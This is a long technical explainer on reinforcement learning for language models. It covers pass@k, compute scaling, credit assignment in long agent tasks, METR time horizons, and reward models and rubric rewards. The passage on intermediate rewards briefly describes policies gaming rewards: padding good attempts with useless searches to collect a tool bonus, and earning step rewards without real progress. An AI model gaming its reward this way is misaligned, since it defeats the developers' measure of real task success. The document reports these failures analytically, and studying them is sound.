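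Making more attempts at each problem usually helps little if the total number of attempts stays fixed. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 64 attempts at one problem has a 47% chance of at least one success. Eight attempts at each of eight such problems have the same chance of producing at least one. This may be why Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 when they held the total number of attempts fixed. Larger groups help when they add to the total computation, or when it matters that the model solves a particular problem. After a long training run had levelled off, NVIDIA used many more attempts per problem, and the share of problems that gave a usable mixture of results rose from 41% to 62%.

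### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If training can only strengthen behavior that already succeeds occasionally, it may never teach a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring the full range of problems it can solve.

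One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

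Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 40% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 21%, and with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school arithmetic set. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25, so guessing does not explain the result there. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast,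 raised pass@k at every k.

Other researchers replied that the training runs had been too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the complaint that many studies stop after a few hundred steps. The best-known long run is NVIDIA's ProRL. According to Khatri and colleagues, NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked. *Scaling Up RL* describes a similar run of about 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), in which pass@1 improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but they can't settle the argument, because Yue and colleagues never disputed that pass@1 rises.

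The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a new skill comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues (2026). Their model had to rewrite a string until only a single letter remained, using at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long to fit. The pretrained model solved no problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After training with GRPO, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several legal steps into one, although its pretraining data contained no examples of this.

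They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which had to simplify logic circuits at four levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits at each level. After training with GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, from the easiest level to the hardest, with 16 attempts at each circuit. Before training, it rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

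The token limit matters a great deal here, because the starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits when the step-by-step solution fitted within it. The model could therefore already carry out the steps and lacked only a way to compress them. Reinforcement learning combined skills the model already had into a method it had practically never used. This is more than Yue and colleagues' account allows for, but less than teaching the model new skills.

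*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that pass@1024 rose on some tasks and fell on others for the same trained models. It usually fell in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics alone raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. The paper's explanation is that pass@k depends mostly on problems with a success rate of around 1 in k, so small shifts in rarely used strategies can raise or lower it.

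They also sorted solutions by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per problem, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the base model. A strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 85% of the time, so many of these strategies were probably rare in the base model rather than new.

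Some of the losses look avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes training that destroys abilities the base model had, and reports that keeping the trained model close to the base model on selected problems reduces the damage. Doing so on every problem may backfire. When Yue and colleagues added a general penalty for moving away from the starting model, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell considerably.

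Much of the dispute depends on how rare a solution must be before an experiment counts it as absent. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is impossible for it. For a user, though, raising a method's success rate from once in 5,000 attempts to half the time amounts to a new ability, and by that practical standard reinforcement learning does add abilities. The zero-success problem limits which ones it can add, because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes, the problems that most need new reasoning give no signal.

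### What more computation buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with the computation spent on reinforcement learning. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computation used, R₀ the pass rate at the start, A the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If B is 2, close to the value they measured for their best method, a run reaches 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so computation beyond that adds almost nothing.

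When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling can change even when the task stays the same. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer attempts also raised it, and a larger model overtook the small one's performance with a sixth of the computation. All these predictions concern new problems from the same collection as the training problems.

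Cheng and colleagues found predictions less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. They also compared the S-curve with a line that has no ceiling and is straight on a logarithmic scale. The two were nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 training steps. By step 350, a run on mathematics had stayed closer to the line, while a run on mathematics and programming had bent towards a ceiling. The early part of a run may therefore not show how near the ceiling is.

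In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord draws a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's charts. Letting o1 use 100 times as much computation to answer AIME problems raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% this way would take about 10,000 times as much. Published data on o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fit the same trend. He estimates more roughly that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much computation for reinforcement learning.

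Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because it began as a tiny share of the total training cost. Ord supposes that it added about 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1, so ten times as much for o3 would have added only about 10%. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining for its Grok 4 model. Once spending on the two is equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord expected cheap gains to end after perhaps one more tenfold increase.

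The 2026 FrontierMath scores show that progress has not slowed since. Reinforcement learning's share of that progress is unknown, so the slope Ord measured may still be right. But he measured it for a few models on one contest, using charts with no numbers on the computation axis, and it may not hold if the training method changes. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues suggest that better methods and larger models can raise the whole curve.

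Ord links the poor slope to the small amount of information in each attempt. This could explain the slope if attempts get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total computation rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. A constant shortage of information cannot explain the slope, because needing 10,000 times as much computation for every gain would move the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without making it flatter.

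## When a long task ends in one result, which steps get the credit?

Suppose a policy has to move a shop's customer records into a new database, which takes 500 steps. At step 12 it chooses between two backup files, one current and one a week old. If it picks the old file, no errors appear, and it carefully converts the wrong data for the remaining 488 steps. The final check finds that customers are missing, so the attempt fails and gets a reward of 0, which doesn't show that the mistake was made at step 12.

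GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so it assigns credit correctly only on average over many attempts. Suppose four attempts in a group of eight chose the current file at step 12 and succeeded. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so all eight push the policy towards choosing the current file at that step. Now suppose the policy chooses at random which of two tables to convert first, and the order makes no difference. Attempts that converted the addresses first are as likely to have succeeded as failed, so the pushes on that choice average out to zero over many groups.

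The pushes on an irrelevant choice cancel only roughly within one group. All eight point the same way by chance with a probability of 2 in 256, so if the other 499 steps are all choices of this kind, about four of them get as strong a push as the choice of file. The combined size of the irrelevant pushes (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 63, compared with 8 for the push that matters. The useful push takes about 62 groups, or 500 attempts, to match the noise, and that number grows in proportion to the number of steps. Assigning credit is harder still in real attempts, because they soon diverge and no longer involve the same choices.

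Comparing every step with one group average adds to the problem. Once the agent has chosen the wrong file, its chance of success is zero, but training still compares each later step with an average of 50%, so it counts 488 competent steps as bad. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) measured this mismatch on a search task with several turns. The mismatch could get much worse as the number of turns grew, and in extreme cases it made the updates noisier than using no comparison value.

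An older way to reduce the noise is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step between an action and the reward. Each step then gets credit mainly for what happens soon after it. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, but one 500 steps away keeps about 0.7%. In the database task, the last command would get about 135 times as much credit as the choice of file.

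Setting γ to 0.999 would keep about 61% of the weight over 500 steps, but it would bring back much of the noise. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a high γ also lets errors build up in methods that learn how good each situation is from their own estimate for the next one. Developers of language models usually don't discount (γ = 1), so distant effects keep their full weight and developers have to reduce the noise in some other way.

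### Estimating the chance of success at each step

The *value* of a situation is the average reward the current policy would get by continuing from there. For a pass/fail task, it is the chance of success. The advantage of a step is the value just after it minus the value just before it. In the database task, the value is 0.5 before step 12 and either 1 or 0 afterwards, and no other step changes it. Anyone who knew the values could assign credit perfectly from one attempt.

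Proximal policy optimization, the method that GRPO simplified, trains a second model to predict these values. It doesn't need a restartable environment, so in principle it is the most widely applicable method. But the second model needs many finished attempts to learn from and a lot of memory. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that it takes about 112 GB when the policy has 7 billion parameters.

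They also checked how good the predictions were on competition mathematics. At each reasoning step, they ran 256 continuations and took the share that succeeded as the true value. The second model's predictions were within 0.05 of that value no more than 65% of the time. For most of the training, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, although an ordinary statistical check had suggested that it was well trained. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because openings resemble the training data and later steps vary more. If that explanation is right, learned values are least reliable on long tasks.

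A language model can also judge an attempt after it has ended. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the policy itself review finished attempts and revise the estimated value of each step. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, in two simulated settings: an online shop (WebShop) and a house described in text where the policy does chores (ALFWorld). The success rate was 7.7% higher than under GRPO on WebShop and 13.8% higher on ALFWorld. Such tasks usually take a few dozen steps at most. In the database example, reviewing the attempt would help only if the model could connect the missing customers with a file it chose 488 steps earlier.

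### Rewarding intermediate steps

Another approach is to reward progress along the way. People can write the step rewards by hand, or a model can score each step. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes AgentPRM, which scores actions by how promising they are and how much progress they make towards the goal. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) describes TRACE, which bases each turn's reward on the probability a fixed model assigns to the correct answer, so the answer must be known in advance.

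Step rewards need something in the environment that shows progress, and they fail when it doesn't reflect progress toward the intended result. If the database policy were rewarded for every table it converted, it would get full reward for converting the wrong file. The rewards would also obscure the mistake, because 488 apparently successful steps would outweigh one failure at the end.

A policy can also learn to collect step rewards without making progress on the task. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains a model to do long web searches and adds a bonus for using the search tools, because rewarding only the answer does little to encourage continued exploration. The bonus is capped and goes only to attempts whose final answer earns some reward. A policy therefore can't earn the bonus by searching endlessly without answering, though it can still collect more of it by adding a few useless searches to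 a good attempt.

According to Interconnects, researchers once saw models that score each step as the most promising way to train AI for mathematics and code, but simpler training on the final result prevailed. It is less clear that the simpler method will work on attempts of a million tokens or more. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long-running agents, that training and evaluation may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. A model's measured progress could then rise without a matching improvement in its work.

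### Branching from a saved state

If the policy can return to an earlier point in an attempt, it can continue from there several times. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of that point's value, so nobody has to predict it. Nine continuations from just before step 12 would give four or five successes, while nine from just after the choice of the old file would give none.

Kazemnejad and colleagues built VinePPO on this idea, which a 2015 method had used in simulators that allow such resets. Resetting is easy with text, because feeding the first part of a solution back into the model restores the situation exactly. VinePPO ran nine continuations from each reasoning step to estimate values, but updated the policy only on the original attempts. Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success, so giving every step equal credit wastes much of the update.

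Each VinePPO training step took up to five times as long as a step of proximal policy optimization (PPO) for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and up to twice as long for one with 7 billion. Yet VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds of the time with the large one. Kazemnejad and colleagues changed only the value estimates, so this is good evidence that better credit assignment was worth the longer steps, at least for mathematics problems with short solutions.

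This takes much more computation on long tasks. Nine continuations from each of 500 steps would be 4,500 continuations, each covering half the task on average, so together they would take as much computation as 2,250 complete attempts. A developer therefore has to choose which steps to branch from. If the attempt contains a single fatal mistake, the developer can find it in about nine tests by testing the midpoint of the attempt, then the midpoint of the half that contains the mistake, and so on.

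Several projects from 2026 adapted branching to agents, models that act over many turns. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model that scores steps to decide which turns to branch from. In the best cases, performance rose by 5.0 points on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real bugs, and by 9.3 points on FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling into holes.

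*TSR* (2026) scored partial attempts by continuing them to the end, and kept the most promising ones. With Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, this beat picking the best of several complete attempts by 8.1 and 9.6 percentage points in two comparisons. The search used only the final reward, so nobody had to define what counted as progress. The continuations required additional computation.

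An agent's results also depend on how its environment responds. *TreeHCA* (2026) trains a search agent and arranges attempts that begin with the same steps into a tree. The value of a decision is an average over both the agent's later choices and the search tool's results. When the search results vary a lot, a few continuations give a poor estimate of that value.

Branching needs an environment that can be saved and restored exactly. For a coding task, this means copying the files and any running programs, but restoring a copy can't undo an email the policy has already sent to a customer. Where states can be saved, training can also begin close to the goal and move the starting point back as the policy improves. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) applies this reverse curriculum to language agents and traces the idea to earlier work in robot control. In the database task, the policy would first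 learn to finish a nearly complete conversion. This would raise the pass rate, but the policy would learn nothing about backup files until the starting point moved back to step 12.

When a state can't be restored, training can still compare attempts that happen to reach the same state. Two attempts may arrive at the same web page and click different links, but their results also depend on everything that happened afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the local comparison more weight when the choice itself explains the difference in results, and less when later chance does. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the weight by how improbable the text was under the policy that wrote it, on the reasoning that unlikely text tends to mark a critical decision. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters,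 this method had the highest average success rates among those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop. It takes almost no extra computation, but it would miss a mistake to which the policy gave a high probability, such as opening the wrong file at step 12 because it always opens the first one in a folder.

### Splitting the plan from the work

A fourth approach splits the task into shorter parts. One model writes a plan of perhaps ten parts, and another model, or the same model in a second stage, carries out each part in 50 steps. If every part has its own check, credit for a part's result has to be divided among only 50 steps, and credit for the whole task's result among only ten planning decisions.

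Checks on the parts are hard to supply. A part can pass its check and still be the wrong thing to do, as when the policy converts every table correctly but works from the old file. Bad execution also lowers the planner's reward. If each of ten parts independently succeeds 90% of the time, even a perfect plan succeeds only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the final result is a noisy measure of the plan's quality.

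Training for commercial agents may mostly avoid the problem of assigning credit across a whole task. OpenAI said at the launch of Deep Research, a product that writes reports from web searches, that it had trained the product on tasks requiring a browser and programming tools, using the same methods as for o1. Interconnects infers that such training makes a model more reliable at the parts of a long job, which are then combined through prompting and longer running times. This is an informed guess, since OpenAI's description was brief. Chen and colleagues call it an open problem how much of the ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness, the software that stores notes, runs tools and restarts failed steps.

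### Does practice on short tasks carry over to long ones?

If agents learn mainly from pieces of long jobs, their success on whole jobs depends on how well that learning transfers. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this by joining school arithmetic problems into chains. The answer to one problem became a number in the next, and only the last answer earned a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in several ways, using the same amount of computation for each, and measured its accuracy on chains of different lengths.

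| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Lengths increasing from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it should have solved 39% of the chains of five (0.828⁵) if its errors were independent, but it solved 3.6%. Solving a chain therefore requires something that solving a single problem does not, such as keeping track of earlier answers. Training on single problems barely improved the model's performance on chains. Training only on the longest chains failed because too few attempts earned any reward.

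Increasing the length of the tasks gradually kept the pass rate high enough to learn from. Motwani and colleagues show in a simplified model that the training signal gets clearer as the number of attempts times the chance of success grows. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, all five steps of a task succeed in about one attempt in three, and all 50 steps of a longer one in about one in 70,000. Training directly on long tasks therefore needs exponentially more attempts as the tasks get longer. When the length increases gradually, the attempts needed for each update grow only in proportion to the length, about as they would with a reward at every step.

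The skill carried over a little to chains longer than those used in training. After training on chains of up to three links, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four, up from 6.7%. Most of that gain came from getting the first three links right more often. The chance of getting the fourth link right once the first three were right, estimated by dividing the accuracy on four links by the accuracy on three, rose only from about 33% to 41%. On chains of eight, the fully trained model reached 2.2%, up from zero.

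Some of the skill also carried over to other subjects. Accuracy on propositional logic rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Accuracy on geometry fell slightly. These results come from a small model and artificial chains whose prompts list every subproblem in order. Every shorter version of a chain also has a known answer, which isn't true of most long jobs.

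Results from agents are also mixed. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained models on 8,000 coding tasks with ordinary GRPO, but they struggled, or even got worse, on unfamiliar kinds of tests with long inputs. *KLong* (2026) had more success after training on a very long task, reproducing research papers. Training on this one long task also improved results on four other benchmarks, including bug fixing and machine learning engineering.

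Training on longer records can also make an agent worse at simple tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on records of different lengths. On one simple task, the agent trained with an 8K horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts. The 16K agent succeeded in three and took nearly twice as many turns. Eight attempts are too few to trust the difference in success, but the 16K agent also took more turns across the whole set of tasks. On another simple task, it often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and broke the script while trying to fix it.

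The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that short training tasks will produce agents able to build a business. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. Patel says he may be reading too much into this, and the remark is weak evidence because it concerns how much text a model can handle, not how long a plan it can carry out. The arithmetic chains are better evidence for his doubt, since practice on the parts barely improved performance on the whole chain until training included the links between them.

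### How long are the tasks that models complete?

METR, a non-profit, publishes the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR records how long people with relevant expertise take to do the tasks, which are mostly in software, then fits a curve of each model's success rate against human time and finds where it crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people 12 hours.

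*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 and its Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview managed about 4 hours. In late 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd estimated 30 to 40 hours for the best public models, but he extrapolated this from Anthropic's general index of capability, and METR did not measure it.

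The highest values are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained to measure its limit. The trend is more certain than the values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

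Making a task ten times longer for people does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

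METR's trend also can't settle the question of transfer. The companies don't publish how long their training tasks are, so longer horizons could come from direct practice on longer tasks. A program could score every task in the original collection. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that none of those tasks involved working with other agents and few penalized a mistake severely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who judged none of the designs useful.

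Figures from inside AI companies are far lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, uses data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real internal tasks that models complete 80% of the time. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, the estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because a specialist working on familiar code may be up to ten times faster than the skilled outsiders METR employs to time tasks. Even if the extrapolated horizons are divided by ten, they are still three to four times as long as the internal estimates.

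## What can serve as the reward when no program can check the answer?

A program could score nearly every task described so far, including the long ones, but none can reliably check medical advice, a legal memo, an essay or a long proof written in ordinary prose. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language model use is open-ended work, such as stories, advice and explanations.

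Training needs too many scores for people to provide them all. Marking R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts at a minute each would take 88,000 hours, or about 44 years of full-time work. Developers therefore collect a limited amount of human judgment and have a model use it to score every attempt. People may choose between answers, list criteria or provide a good answer for comparison. In some methods they provide almost nothing, and the model being trained judges its own answers.

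### Reward models

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. A reward model turns such choices into scores. It gives each answer a number r, and developers train it so that the numbers predict people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made. The trained model can then score millions of new answers. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they used it to turn text predictors into chatbots.

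Only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding 10 to every score would leave every predicted choice the same. This suits GRPO, which also compares answers to the same request. But a score doesn't show whether an answer won on substance or style. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, and the biases of the people who made the choices. Collecting more preferences also can't overcome the limits of what people are able to judge. A patient comparing two pieces of medical advice can say which is more convincing but may not know which is correct.

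### Rubric rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. A judge model reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The rubric for grading the answer has four criteria, and the last is a penalty.

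| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | met | met | |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | +5 | met | | |
| Suggests another way to ease the pain | +3 | | met | |
| Says that a normal dose is safe | −6 | | met | met |
| **Score** | | 13/16 = 0.81 | 5/16 = 0.31 | −6/16 = −0.38 |

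The denominator leaves out the penalty, so an answer that does everything right scores 1. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, uses this formula with weights from −10 to +10. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria.

Descriptions of HealthBench differ on what happens to negative scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises them to 0 for each answer, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps them and limits only the average over all conversations. The difference hardly matters for ranking finished models, but it would matter in training. If the dangerous answer C scored 0, it would tie with a vague but harmless answer that met no criterion, and GRPO would not favor the harmless one.

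A list also makes the judge's work easier, because it can check one criterion at a time. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft-SVeRL* using instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, so they knew the right verdicts. When they asked GPT-OSS-20B whether an answer followed all its instructions, it accepted only 48% of the answers that did. When they asked about each instruction separately, it recognised 87% of the instructions that had been followed. It also caught a slightly larger share of the failures (72% compared with 66%). Averaging the verdicts on several criteria reduces the noise further, if the judge's mistakes on different criteria are not closely related.

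A rubric can give partial credit to answers that should get none. Answer B earns 0.31 despite its false claim that ibuprofen is safe for a patient on warfarin. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by marking some criteria as essential. An answer that clearly fails any of them gets a reward of 0, however well it does on the other criteria.

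Yu and colleagues also give the judge as little as possible to decide. For questions about images, a model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a position, and a program compares it with the correct one. The judge scores only the criteria that require understanding language. This raised the average score across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with ordinary RLVR, depending on the training data. The gain is small, but many tasks that look uncheckable have parts that a program could check. In a legal memo, for example, a program could confirm that the cited cases exist, and the judge could score the strength of the argument.

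### Results from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored them against the rubric, and the GRPO training algorithm used the scores as rewards. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric.

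A smaller experiment separates the ingredients. Here the researchers used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
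| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, and the rubric made that knowledge easier to use. In all three rubric runs, the judge read the criteria and then gave a single rating, which worked better overall than adding up the criteria's weights by formula.

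The weights seem to matter little. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the penalties left it unchanged, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the penalties didn't help because a model wrote them without knowing which mistakes the policy would make.

HealthBench favors this method because it also scores answers by rubric. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning which answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, provides better evidence. On it, the model trained on science rubrics did up to 7% better in relative terms than the one trained on plain ratings.

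Model-written rubrics can be worse than human-written ones, and even worse than no rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones made judges 27% more accurate on one set of difficult comparisons. On another, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. The model-written rubrics that matched the physicians' were based on a reference answer.

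Experts can also contribute by grading a few examples. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, developed such a method at the investment company Vanguard for searching financial documents. The policy rewrites a user's question so that a search engine finds better results. Experts graded roughly 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria:

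- whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent (0.35)
- whether it names the important people, dates and things (0.25)
- whether it is specific (0.25)
- whether it is well formed (0.15)

Before training, they checked that a judge model using the rubric ranked rewrites the way the experts had. The reward then combined the rubric score with a measure of how well the search went.

The method was tested on Natural Questions, a collection of general-knowledge questions, rather than on financial documents. Recall@3 is the share of questions for which the top three results include the answer. MRR@3 is the average of a score given to each question, which is 1 if the answer is in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 0 otherwise.

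| Reward | Groups with a usable signal | Recall@3 | MRR@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the question as asked) | | 71.9% | 0.630 |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% | 0.589 |
| Graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% | 0.630 |
| Graded search result and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% | 0.655 |

The published gains, up to 6% in Recall@3 and 6.7% in MRR@3, are percentage-point improvements over the pass/fail reward, which produced rewrites worse than the original questions. Compared with using the original questions, the full method improved Recall@3 by only 2.1 points.

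The table also shows what the experts contributed. Grading the search result made more than six times as many groups usable as the pass/fail reward, but the trained model did no better than using the question unchanged. The rubric made few additional groups usable, yet the results improved. A finer reward gives the policy something to learn from, but it must also give better outputs higher scores.

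### Using a reference answer

For many questions, an expert has already written a good answer, but no program can check whether another answer agrees with it. A judge model can recognize that "take paracetamol instead" and "avoid ibuprofen and use acetaminophen" give the same advice, even though they share no important words.

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge answers in medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education. Different models usually gave the same yes-or-no verdicts when they had an expert's answer to compare with. Having that answer makes judging closer to reading comprehension than to practising medicine, and a judge with about 7 billion parameters was enough for all five fields. Because free-form answers are often partly right, they also replaced the yes or no with a graded score. Agreement among judges is some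 evidence that they are correct, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

Another method needs no judge at all. The policy reasons about the question, and the training procedure then calculates how probable the reference answer would be as the next thing the policy wrote. Reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable gets a higher reward:

reward = log P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

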